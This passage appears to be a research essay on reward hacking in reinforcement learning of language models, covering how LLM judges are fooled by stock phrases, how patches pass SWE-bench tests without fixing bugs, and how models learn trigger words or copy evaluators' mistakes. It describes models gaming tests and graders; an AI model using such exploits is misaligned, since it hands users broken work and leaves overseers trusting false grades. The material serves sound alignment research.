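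The worst false-positive rates for language-model judges come from deliberate attempts to fool them. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues tried single symbols and stock openings such as "let's reason step by step". According to the survey, these raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B but to only 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu searched each judge's own output distribution for strings that would flip its verdict, and got false-positive rates above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Gupta and Joshi describe this as an upper bound. With more realistic strings, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

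In the example, the wrong output was sure to pass, so a trick that works 23% of the time isn't a reachable false positive in the same sense. A model with a 70% chance of solving the problem honestly would lose reward by replacing its answer with the trick. If it can attach the trick to its best answer instead, it gains reward without changing the answer. The trick changes the model's answer only when it works more often than honest effort, or when the model can predict when it will work.

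### Tests of code

For coding tasks, the best evidence on $f$ comes from Rajan (2026). *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and had a language model try to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug. The model saw the bug description, the tests that a fix has to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix written by the project's developers. One successful patch behaved differently when a particular test function called it. Another set some database options only for the exact file names in the test.

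A patch that passes the tests may still be correct, so Rajan also ran each passing patch and the reference fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if some passing patch gave a different result from the reference. A stricter count included only differences on inputs that the bug description mentions. The table gives the share of hackable tasks under each count, along with the value of $f(1-s)$ that share would imply for a model that solves 70% of tasks honestly. The $f(1-s)$ values are illustrative and were not calculated by Rajan.

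| Attacker | Any difference | Implied advantage | Difference on a described input | Implied advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the reference fix | 22.4% | 6.7 points | 8.2% | 2.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown the reference fix | 57.8% | 17.3 points | 21.8% | 6.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown it | 32.0% | 9.6 points | 10.2% | 3.1 points |

If the model solves 95% of tasks, each of these advantages is one sixth as large.

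The survey's figure of 28.5% for this benchmark comes from the first version of Rajan's paper, which counted 14 of the 49 tasks as hackable. Rajan later found that on three of these, the only "exploits" that passed were the correct fix, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%.

These shares are upper bounds on how often an ordinary model would exploit the tests, because they come from deliberate search. The attacker was told to cheat and could read the tests, which a model taking SWE-bench Verified can't do. A patch that behaves differently from the reference may also be a legitimate alternative. But the shares probably underestimate what the tests would let through. Across three runs, Sonnet 5.5 found at least one such patch on 35 of the 49 tasks, and a more persistent attacker might have found more.

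The implied advantages are probably too high for another reason. The formula assumes that flawed tasks are as hard as the rest, but they seem to be easier. Across 134 models, the average pass rate was 63.5% on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack in its first run, and 25.7% on the others. With the overall average of about 47% as $s$, the formula gives an advantage of 30 points. With the pass rate on the hackable tasks themselves, it gives 21. (Some of those passes may be wrong patches too, so even this comparison is rough.)

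Some of the passing solutions that models submit also appear to be wrong when nobody has asked them to cheat. SWE-smith is a public collection of coding attempts that passed their tests, and its makers used it to train another model. Rajan checked 873 of these attempts and judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes, though the figure ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on which reviews are counted. In two other collections, the figures were 5.4% and 2.3%. On the public leaderboard of a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, only 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) from the top models were judged clearly wrong. Language models made all of these judgments, and no person labeled the cases.

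These percentages are shares of passing patches, and $f$ is a share of tasks, so the two aren't directly comparable. Many of the wrong fixes look like honest but incomplete work. Such mistakes reduce the advantage of modeling the grader, because the intent-following policy benefits from them too. Others look less like honest mistakes, such as a patch in SWE-smith that checked for the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a prepared table.

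Two audits by OpenAI show how common the opposite error is. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned, and in 18.8% they checked for features that nobody had requested. OpenAI chose these tasks because the model struggled with them, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks make up 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16.4%, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 have similar flaws.

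The second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked at the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. An automated review with a final human check marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a separate panel of engineers marked 34.1%. Most of the problems were again overly strict tests or incomplete task descriptions. Tests that let an incomplete fix pass were the main problem in 4.1% of tasks according to the automated review and 9.4% according to the engineers. An $f$ of 5% is within the range of these figures, which didn't come from an attack.

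The benchmark's maintainers then repaired or retired 480 of the tasks. Rajan again searched deliberately for hacks in a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, and could still hack 23 of them.

A false negative counts as a reversed grade only if the grader also accepts a wrong solution that the policy can produce, so the share of tasks with overly strict tests is not an estimate of $g$. In one of OpenAI's examples, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description doesn't contain. A fix with a different function name fails whether or not it is correct, and a model that guesses the name can submit a correct fix that passes. On another task, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled from a project's release notes that a later version had added a parameter called `edit_only`, and reasoned that the hidden tests would check for it. GPT-5.2 was modeling the grader,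 but the user still gets a working fix.

The item in OpenAI's list closest to a reversed grade is a misleading task description, which points the model toward one behavior while the tests require another. A wrong answer key could also reverse a grade. The survey reports errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, an older coding benchmark, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks. But a policy can exploit a wrong key only if it can predict the particular mistake, so these rates are upper limits on $g$, and probably very loose ones. None of these studies counts reversed grades directly, which is the biggest gap in the evidence because $g$ is the term that competence doesn't remove.

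Attempts to reduce $f$ can also raise $g$. Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the exploits it had found, and the reference fix failed 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result. If a developer adds such a test to the suite without checking it, the correct solution will fail. If the exploit still passes, the reachable false positive becomes a reversed grade.

### How much reward honesty costs

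In a discussion under her 2022 essay, Cotra said she expected an honest policy to get significantly less reward than one that plays the training game, because people have large blind spots and biases that affect how they give rewards. In the formula, many of her cases, such as the rater with a false belief, are reversed grades, which don't go away as the model becomes more capable.

One reader replied that the size of the gap depends on how people allocate rewards, and that a clever scheme might bring the reward for truthfulness close to the maximum. In the reader's idealized example, a person has uncertain but well-calibrated beliefs, so 90% of the things they are 90% sure of are true. The obvious way to reward a model is to give it more for answers the person finds more probable. This favors a model that always tells the person what they already think, and penalizes an honest one whenever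 the person is wrong.

The reader's alternative was to ask many questions and penalize any set of answers with a simple pattern that the person would consider extremely unlikely. Suppose there are 100 unrelated questions, and the person is 90% sure of the answer to each. They should expect to be wrong about ten times. By their own estimate, the chance that they are right on all 100 is about 1 in 38,000, so a model that agrees with them every time gets the penalty. An honest model disagrees about ten times and almost never gets it. The person makes the same errors under both schemes, but an honest model loses much less reward under the second.

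The reader admitted that this doesn't work in practice, because people aren't calibrated in this way. If someone is 90% sure of each of a hundred things and wrong about forty of them, the honest answers look just as suspicious as the flattering ones. A more practical option is to train only on questions whose answers the evaluators are extremely confident about. That would lower both $f$ and $g$, but the model would get no training on subjects where people are unsure, which may be where we most want its help.

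Cotra agreed that the problem didn't seem impossible. She said her claim was about a naive version of training with human feedback. She expected better methods to narrow the gap, such as giving evaluators AI assistants or asking different versions of the AI the same question to check for consistency. But she thought some gap would probably remain, so that a policy that is sometimes dishonest would still do better than one that never is. So the two of them mostly disagreed about how far effort could shrink the gap.

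Cotra considered several remedies in *Appendices*, published on Cold Takes, including having better-informed people grade the model's conversations with less-informed ones. If people who know that the Earth is round grade its answers to people who think it is flat, telling the second group what they want to hear would no longer earn the model good grades. But the company can only afford evaluators who are so well informed, and the model can act as if the best-informed group is always watching. She compares this to the Catholic Church of the 1400s training a model with its brightest scholars as graders, which would leave any errors that all of the scholars shared.

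Another idea is to use many different evaluators, in the hope that their biases cancel out. Cotra thinks this would help somewhat, because a model that can't tell whether a conservative or a liberal will grade it has less reason to slant its answer. In the terms used here, diversity turns part of the predictable error into noise. It doesn't help with biases that nearly everyone has, such as Cotra's example of a liking for flattery. The model may also pick up clues about who is likely to be grading.

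Cotra is more optimistic about asking the model to justify its answers in fields like math and physics, where proofs and demonstrations take little effort and settle the question. In policy or economics, she expects that the persuasive argument will too often not be the correct one. This fits the measurements above, which come almost entirely from math and code. They give us reason to think that the penalty for honesty in those fields is a few points and that some of it disappears as models improve. We know much less about the fields that worried her most, where both the share of reversed grades and the effect of better reward schemes remain guesses.

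### The cost of modeling the grader

The comparison so far assumes that the evaluator-model policy knows about every flaw without effort, but in practice, working out what a grader checks takes effort that could have gone into the task. In the worked example, the advantage was 2.5 points for an assistant that solves 70% of tasks. That advantage disappears if thinking about the grader lowers the assistant's solve rate by about 2.7 points on the 94% of tasks without flaws. For an assistant that solves 95% of tasks, a drop of about 1.3 points is enough. So when flaws are rare and hard to find, doing the task may earn more reward. Cotra similarly notes that opportunities for a model to hack the servers that record its rewards may be rare, and that getting reward in more normal ways may take less time and computation. She considers such hacking more speculative than playing to human biases.

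The risk of getting caught also discourages exploits. Suppose a pass is worth 1, a fail is worth 0, and a discovered exploit is worth −1. If the chance of discovery is $q$, an exploit is worth $1-2q$ on average, and an honest attempt on a task with a reachable false positive is worth $s$. The exploit is better only if $q$ is below $(1-s)/2$, which is 15% for an assistant that solves 70% of tasks and 2.5% for one that solves 95%. Even occasional audits could therefore deter a very capable model from using false positives, as long as the auditors can recognize them. Exploiting reversed grades is harder to deter because the honest solution gets 0. The exploit is then better until the chance of discovery reaches 50%, or a little over a third if the same audits also give correct solutions the marks they deserved.

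## What reinforcement learning does with random and patterned errors

The worked example compared two finished policies, one of which already modeled every flaw in its grader. A policy starts training without that information, so whether a flaw ever changes its behavior depends partly on which answers it happens to sample.

### Random errors

Rad and colleagues analyzed the simplest case, in which the grader's errors are random. They studied GRPO, a common training algorithm that has the model write several answers to each question. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average mark from the answer's mark and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

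Let $w$ be the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong. A correct answer's expected mark is higher than a wrong answer's by Youden's $J$, so its expected advantage is higher by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the marks. The share of wrong answers then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of training. The factor $w(1-w)$ enters twice, for two reasons. The algorithm learns by comparing right answers with wrong ones, so it learns little when either kind is rare. A model's probabilities also come from adjustable scores, and the same change in a score moves a probability much less when it is already close to 0 or 1.

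This is a replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A type spreads if its fitness is above the population's average. Here the types are right and wrong answers, and each type's fitness is its expected advantage.

Since everything else in the equation is positive, the sign of $J$ determines the outcome. If $J$ is above 0, $w$ falls until nearly all answers are correct. If $J$ is 0, $w$ has no tendency to move. If $J$ is below 0, $w$ rises until nearly all answers are wrong. As long as $J$ stays above 0, a worse grader makes learning slower but doesn't change where it ends.

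The slowdown can be large, though. With the earlier grader, which has 30% false positives, 30% false negatives and a $J$ of 0.4, the model improves 40% as fast as it would with a perfect grader when half of the answers are wrong, but only about 25% as fast when a tenth are wrong. When most answers are correct, a perfect grader's marks barely vary, so dividing by their standard deviation gives the rare wrong answer a very large penalty. Random errors keep the marks varied, which keeps the penalty small.

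Late in training with a perfect grader, doubling the training time cuts the share of wrong answers to a quarter. If the grader has any random false negatives, doubling the time only halves that share. A run with a fixed budget can therefore stop well short of the long-run accuracy the theory predicts. The prediction also holds only if the model occasionally gets a question right, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

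To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python problems and flipped some of the marks at random. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was above 0 and fell when it was below 0. Gupta and Joshi report that at a $J$ of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when all marks were correct. So the noise lowered the score within the length of this experiment, and the size of the drop depended on more than $J$.

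### How much noise training tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found much more tolerance of grader error. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems and flipped the marks on a random share of them, so that every correct answer to those problems got 0 and every wrong answer got 1. With 40% of problems flipped, which gives a $J$ of 0.2, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%. With correct marks, it peaked at 75.85%. Training collapsed when they flipped 50%, where $J$ is 0.

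Each of these flips is a reversed grade. Reversed grades on 40% of questions had little effect here because nobody could predict them, whereas in the worked example, predictable reversals on just 1% of tasks gave the evaluator-model policy a lasting advantage. A policy that knew which questions had flipped marks would have earned more reward by getting them wrong, but those questions were chosen at random and the model had little opportunity to memorize them. The reported results cover the first 150 training steps, or about 19,200 of the 57,000 questions at 128 per step, so most questions would have come up at most once.

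This tolerance has exceptions. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematical reasoning, handled noise badly. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's training collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

It is also unclear which kind of random error is worse. Lv and colleagues flipped the marks for whole questions because they thought flipping individual marks would only slow training. But in experiments by Plesner that Gupta and Joshi summarize, flipping 10% of individual marks lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2.

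Lv and colleagues suspected that a model can learn mathematics despite many wrong marks because wrong answers often contain useful reasoning and training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%. It then declined because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of room to give a final answer, sometimes after it had already found the correct one.

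A grader that only counts phrases has a very large error, but here the rewarded phrases accompanied good work for a while. The result also depends on what the model had learned beforehand. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had been exposed to MATH-500 problems before this kind of training, which would explain why it improves on that benchmark even with meaningless rewards. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced clear gains. A Llama model trained on spurious rewards fell below its baseline accuracy.

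Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the tolerance results more directly. Earlier researchers had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using its own wrong answers as the answer key, and found that it still improved a great deal. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were correct. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4% of the data and trained the model on the remaining 12,769 problems.

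With every answer in the key now wrong, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than it did with a correct key, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from the AIME and AMC, two American math competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Some of the competition problems came out after the base model's last update, so it can't have memorized those.

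The wrong key came from the model's own mistakes, so the model could match it easily, and its average reward was 149% higher than with the correct key. Its outputs also became less varied, and when Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than the untrained model did. A key of random integers was worse, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's.

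Both results are hard to reconcile with the replicator equation. If every correct answer fails, $J$ can't be above 0, so the equation predicts that the model will unlearn the correct answer to each question it trains on. But the equation describes one question at a time, and an answer key that is wrong in a different way on each question doesn't give the model a general rule for getting new questions wrong.

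At moderate levels of noise, the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang found that making half of the key wrong lowered the MATH-500 score by about 3 points, even with the best training algorithm they tried. Lv and colleagues saw a drop of 3.8 points with 40% of questions flipped. They called the model robust because they compared that drop with a gain of about 70 points, while Zhu and Kang compared their result with the score from training on a correct key. Zhu and Kang found no safe level of noise, as even a key that was 10% wrong lowered the score by 1.5 points.

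Zhu and Kang's more important objection is that Lv and colleagues' errors are random, whereas a rule-based checker with a wrong answer key makes the same mistake every time. To study natural errors, they corrected the faulty annotations in 600 database-query tasks (the 62% mentioned earlier) and trained five models on each version. Models trained on the original tasks scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. Cai and colleagues' correction method, designed for random noise, didn't reliably help.

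### Errors the model can learn to trigger

A flaw that works the same way on every question is much easier to exploit than a wrong answer key, whose mistakes differ from question to question. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built flaws of the first kind into a grader to see how they affect training.

The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums exactly, so the researchers could track true accuracy while training the models on a flawed grader's marks. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. At each step, each model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached around 90% when trained with an exact grader.

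The table gives final accuracy on 500 new questions for some of the errors they tried.

| What the grader did | OLMo3-7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.2% | 20.6% |
| Marked every answer correctly | 93.5% | 85.6% |
| Accepted 50% of wrong answers at random | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| Rejected 50% of correct answers at random | 80.0% | 84.1% |
| Rejected correct answers in a common math format | 93.0% | 85.2% |
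| Accepted answers within 10% of the correct one | 54.3% | 69.2% |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 2.0% | 0.6% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the flawed runs into three outcomes. In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up close to the accuracy it would have reached with an exact grader. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stops at a lower level. In a collapse, accuracy falls, sometimes to almost nothing. Random errors caused delays, although OLMo's 80.0% after 500 steps is far enough below 93.5% that "delay" understates the gap.

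Patterned false negatives also delayed learning without preventing it, because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme version, the grader rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo fooled the language detector by filling its answers with repeated English words. Both then learned the arithmetic because, as with the decimal answers earlier, they could avoid the error and still answer correctly.

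The harmful errors were patterned false positives. With the 10% tolerance, nearly every answer passed by about step 50. GRPO-style training learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same question, so if they all pass, every advantage is zero and learning stops. The models had learned to give roughly correct answers, and exact ones earned no extra reward. Shang and colleagues similarly show that rewarding partly correct outputs can hold training back if the model starts out much more likely to produce those than fully correct ones.

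### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

The two keyword errors had different effects, although in both cases one word guarantees a pass. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of an ordinary solution and mostly still did the sum. With "python", they wrote something that looked like a Python program and then made up its output. In one example, the model, which had no way to run code, gave −33.054 as the answer to a sum whose correct answer is 79.637.

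So training reinforced the word along with whatever else the model did when it used that word. To measure whether this other behavior helps or hurts, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$. They collect the set $S_t$ of answers that contain the trigger, and average the advantage that each would have had under an exact grader:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

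$A^*$ is the same advantage as before, but calculated from true correctness. Suppose a model writes four answers and two are correct. The average mark and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1. If the trigger appears in both correct answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. If it appears only in a wrong answer, its conditional advantage is −1.

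Egashira and colleagues then ran about 60 more training runs on OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Before each run, they already knew the phrase's conditional advantage and how often the untrained model used it. These are four of the phrases:

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
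| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases are part of normal working, so rewarding them led to a plateau. The last two have almost the same conditional advantage but opposite outcomes. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt over and over without answering. "Let me verify" was rarer. The model was also earning reward for correct sums, which seldom contained the phrase, and it disappeared before training could reinforce it.

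Gupta and Joshi call a patterned false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. By this definition, the same flaw can be exploitable for one model and not for another. Egashira and colleagues also trained an instruction-tuned version of Qwen. This model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that had ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

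This fits Shang and colleagues' result that errors on outputs the model almost never produces do little harm. They prove this in a simplified setting, and the guarantee covers only outputs whose initial probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. A flaw that is out of reach in a short run may therefore be within reach in a long one.

A trigger also has to be reliable. When "python" earned a pass only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned the arithmetic almost normally. But they began with only about 20% of their sums correct, so using the word initially gave them a better chance of passing than doing the sums. Presumably their arithmetic improved before they learned to rely on it.

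### A smaller error that did more harm

With the tolerance error, the grader accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low. Egashira and colleagues then removed half of this range, so that the grader accepted errors in only one direction. The one-sided grader makes fewer mistakes on any given set of answers, but training with it produced worse models, especially with OLMo.

Suppose the correct answer is 100 and the model's estimates are usually within 5 of whatever it aims for. If the model aims for 100, a grader that accepts anything from 90 to 110 will pass these estimates, so the model has no incentive to become more accurate or to aim higher or lower. If the grader accepts only 100 to 110, about half of them fail. They would all pass if the model aimed for 105, so this grader rewards overestimating. Egashira and colleagues likewise suggest that a one-sided range pushes the model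 to overestimate or underestimate.

In both versions, the false-positive rate ended up close to 100% as the models' answers changed. A grader's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to the damage its errors will do.

Checking some of the work exactly helps, but how much it helps depends on the flaw. When Egashira and colleagues switched to the exact grader once every ten steps, the plateaus mostly turned into delays. Preventing the "python" collapse required using the exact grader every second step. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct sums, which passed under both graders.

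These experiments used artificial flaws, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar results with real graders. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that accepted stock openings, about 94% of the model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". Li and colleagues used another judge, and 5 of 10 runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But natural flaws are not always this damaging. In a study by Zhang, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points and changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20. Gaps that differ from one coding problem to the next are harder for a model to learn to exploit than a phrase that always works.

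### When hacks crowd out correct answers

A model in training may produce both correct answers and exploits, which its grader rewards equally. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive a condition for when the exploits become more common. They call any wrong answer that the grader accepts a hack and assume the grader never rejects a correct answer. Every answer is then correct, a hack, or rejected. The share of answers that the grader accepts is $a$, and the hacked share, $h$, is the fraction of accepted answers that are hacks.

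Training changes the model's weights in the direction that raises $a$ fastest. Each of the three groups also has its own direction, the change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. Call these $s_C$ for correct answers, $s_H$ for hacks and $s_R$ for rejected answers. Because the three probabilities always add up to 1, the direction of training can be written as

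$$a(1-a)\left[(s_C - s_R) + h\,(s_H - s_C)\right]$$

The hacked share rises if this direction favors hacks over correct answers, which means that its dot product with $s_H - s_C$ is positive. (A dot product is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they broadly oppose each other.) Multiplying out gives the condition:

$$\underbrace{(s_H - s_C)\cdot(s_C - s_R)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}} + \underbrace{h\,\lVert s_H - s_C\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}} > 0$$

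Leakage is positive if the changes that help the model produce correct answers instead of rejected ones also favor hacks over correct answers. For example, a coding assistant that gets better at working out what tests require may write more correct code but improve even faster at writing special cases for those tests. Leakage can also be negative. An assistant that learns how to compute a median properly may rely less on special cases.

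Hack bias comes from the reward that hacks earn. As hacks make up a larger share of accepted answers, they contribute more to the direction of training. Hack bias is never negative, so only negative leakage can hold the hacked share down.

The simplest case is a model that can give only three answers, one of each kind, and has a separate adjustable score for each. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is $2h$, so the hacked share rises if $h$ is above one half. The grader rewards the correct answer and the hack equally, and training favors whichever one the model already gives more often. In a language model, the three kinds of answer share weights, which moves this threshold. If leakage were −0.2 and nothing else changed, the hacked share would rise once hacks made up more than 10% of accepted answers. If leakage were positive, it would rise from any starting share.

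Growth in the hacked share can accelerate because $h$ appears in the condition. As the share rises, hack bias gets larger, which makes the share rise faster. Moya and colleagues caution that the condition describes a single moment. The directions change as the model learns, so hacking that is growing now may stop growing later.

A rising hacked share also doesn't always mean the model is getting worse. Suppose the grader accepts 50% of answers at first and 80% later, while the hacked share rises from 20% to 40%. The share of all answers that are correct goes from 40% to 48%. If the hacked share had risen to 60%, the correct share would have dropped to 32%. Moya and colleagues saw correctness both rise and fall in a simulated one-step learning problem. When 10% of the accepted answers were hacks at the start, correctness improved throughout. At 30%, it improved and then declined, and at 50%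 it declined from the beginning.

They also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing digits according to a set of rules. The grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had the right last two digits but errors earlier on, so copying it was a hack. They first trained the model on a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers, then ran GRPO. By the end, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Someone who saw only the grader's marks could not tell this run from one in which the model learned the task perfectly.

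This result shows that training can amplify a hack until almost no honest work is left. It provides little evidence about how easily a model would discover a hack, because the researchers had put the hack in every prompt and demonstrated it in advance.

### A learned trigger is not a model of the grader

These exploits need not be early versions of the evaluator-model policy. In each run, a single flaw stayed the same throughout, so one fixed habit was enough to exploit it. Like the boat-racing agent in CoastRunners, a model that begins every answer with "Certainly" needn't have any concept of a grader.

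The phrase "let me verify" is the clearest evidence that the policy was doing something simpler than predicting its marks. Writing the phrase would have guaranteed a pass on every question, so a policy that predicted its marks accurately would have written it every time. OLMo instead stopped using it and got 89% of its sums right, so it missed about 11 points of available reward. The version of Qwen that never wrote "python" missed available reward in the same way.

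The "python" collapse supports the same conclusion. An evaluator-model policy could put the word in a correct solution and get the same mark, so it would have no reason to invent a program's output or prefer a wrong sum to the right one. The models gave wrong sums because the answers in which they had first written "python" contained fake code, and training reinforced the fake code along with the word.

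These results don't show that reinforcement learning can't produce a general model of the grader. The experiments mostly used small models and short runs, and the prompts didn't describe how the grader worked. Because there was only one flaw to exploit, a more general understanding of the grader would have earned the models no more reward than the habit did.

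## Whether a learner copies its evaluator's mistakes

In the experiments with flawed verifiers, a model could learn about its grader only from the marks its own answers received. In supervised learning, a model is trained to reproduce the evaluator's own answers, including the mistakes. Before most of the work on flawed verifiers existed, researchers were already asking whether a model trained this way learns the subject or the evaluator.

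### Reporting the facts or predicting a person's answer

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that operates a vault that holds a diamond. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. But a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake can look just as good. The AI must have some internal representation of the swap, or it couldn't predict the video so accurately, so they propose training an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

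Training a reporter on people's answers about situations simple enough for them to understand could produce either a direct translator or a human simulator. A direct translator puts what the AI has worked out about the vault into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that. If a thief leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it's still there.

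The direct translator corresponds to an intent-following policy and the human simulator to an evaluator-model policy, except that these reporters answer questions instead of choosing outputs to be graded. Wherever the person is right, both reporters give the same answer and get the same loss, the penalty that training tries to minimize. So even with perfect training data, which reporter we get depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues regard this as a more fundamental obstacle than mistakes in the data. If the AI's picture of the world is very different from ours, translating it could take a more complicated program than imitating human reasoning, and a learner that favors simple programs would then learn the human simulator.

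### The best predictor of human ratings

A single mistake in the training data makes the human simulator fit the data better than the direct translator, because only the simulator reproduces the mistake. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considers this a central difficulty. He argues that people's errors as raters are regular and easy to describe, so the best predictor of their ratings has to include those errors. On this view, a more capable learner or a larger dataset doesn't help, since both bring the model closer to the best predictor.

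The effect of labeling errors on the best predictor's answers depends on their pattern as well as their rate. Suppose people label handwritten digits and mark 20% of the ones as sevens. If they do this at random, the best predictor assigns each of these digits an 80% chance of being labeled "one", so its top answer is always correct. If they instead mislabel all the ones with a long upper stroke and no others, the error rate is still 20%, but the best predictor calls those digits sevens.

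The argument also concerns a limit that real training may not reach. We can estimate how much data it would take, using an idealized learner that looks for the shortest combined description of a rule and of the labels that the rule fails to predict. Let $e$ be the share of labels that are wrong. A direct translator can't foresee which ones these are, so the best it can do is allow for a chance $e$ of a mismatch every time. This costs it

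$$H(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits per label. A human simulator that predicts every error avoids this cost, but its own description may be longer by some number of bits, $K$. With $n$ labels, the human simulator wins when

$$n\,H(e) > K$$

With 100,000 labels and 1% errors, the left side is about 8,100 bits, or one kilobyte. A rule like "people prefer the longer answer" should take much less than that to describe, so this learner would copy it. A thousand unrelated slips would take about a kilobyte to list, so memorizing them gains nothing. Neural networks don't count bits, but the formula shows why the error rate alone can't determine whether a learner copies the mistakes. It also shows why Christiano and colleagues worry more about inductive bias. If the human simulator is the simpler program, $K$ is negative, and the learner chooses it even when $e$ is zero.

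Christiano and colleagues are more optimistic than Yudkowsky about the errors themselves. If a learner did favor the direct translator, a few mistakes wouldn't overturn that preference. For example, if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, training could tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. People could abstain whenever they are unsure, an AI critic could point out how they might be mistaken, and developers could recheck the few examples that most influence the result. They think even one error in a billion might be achievable this way. That is far below the error rates of the graders described earlier, many of which are wrong on at least several percent of outputs.

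### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

The opposing argument is that a pretrained model already knows a lot about the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task the evaluator has in mind, and even flawed labels can do this. To copy the evaluator's particular mistakes, the model would have to learn something new, which may be harder.

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with a small model in the role of the fallible human. They trained the small model (the supervisor) on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model (the student) on the supervisor's labels, and a second copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

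$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

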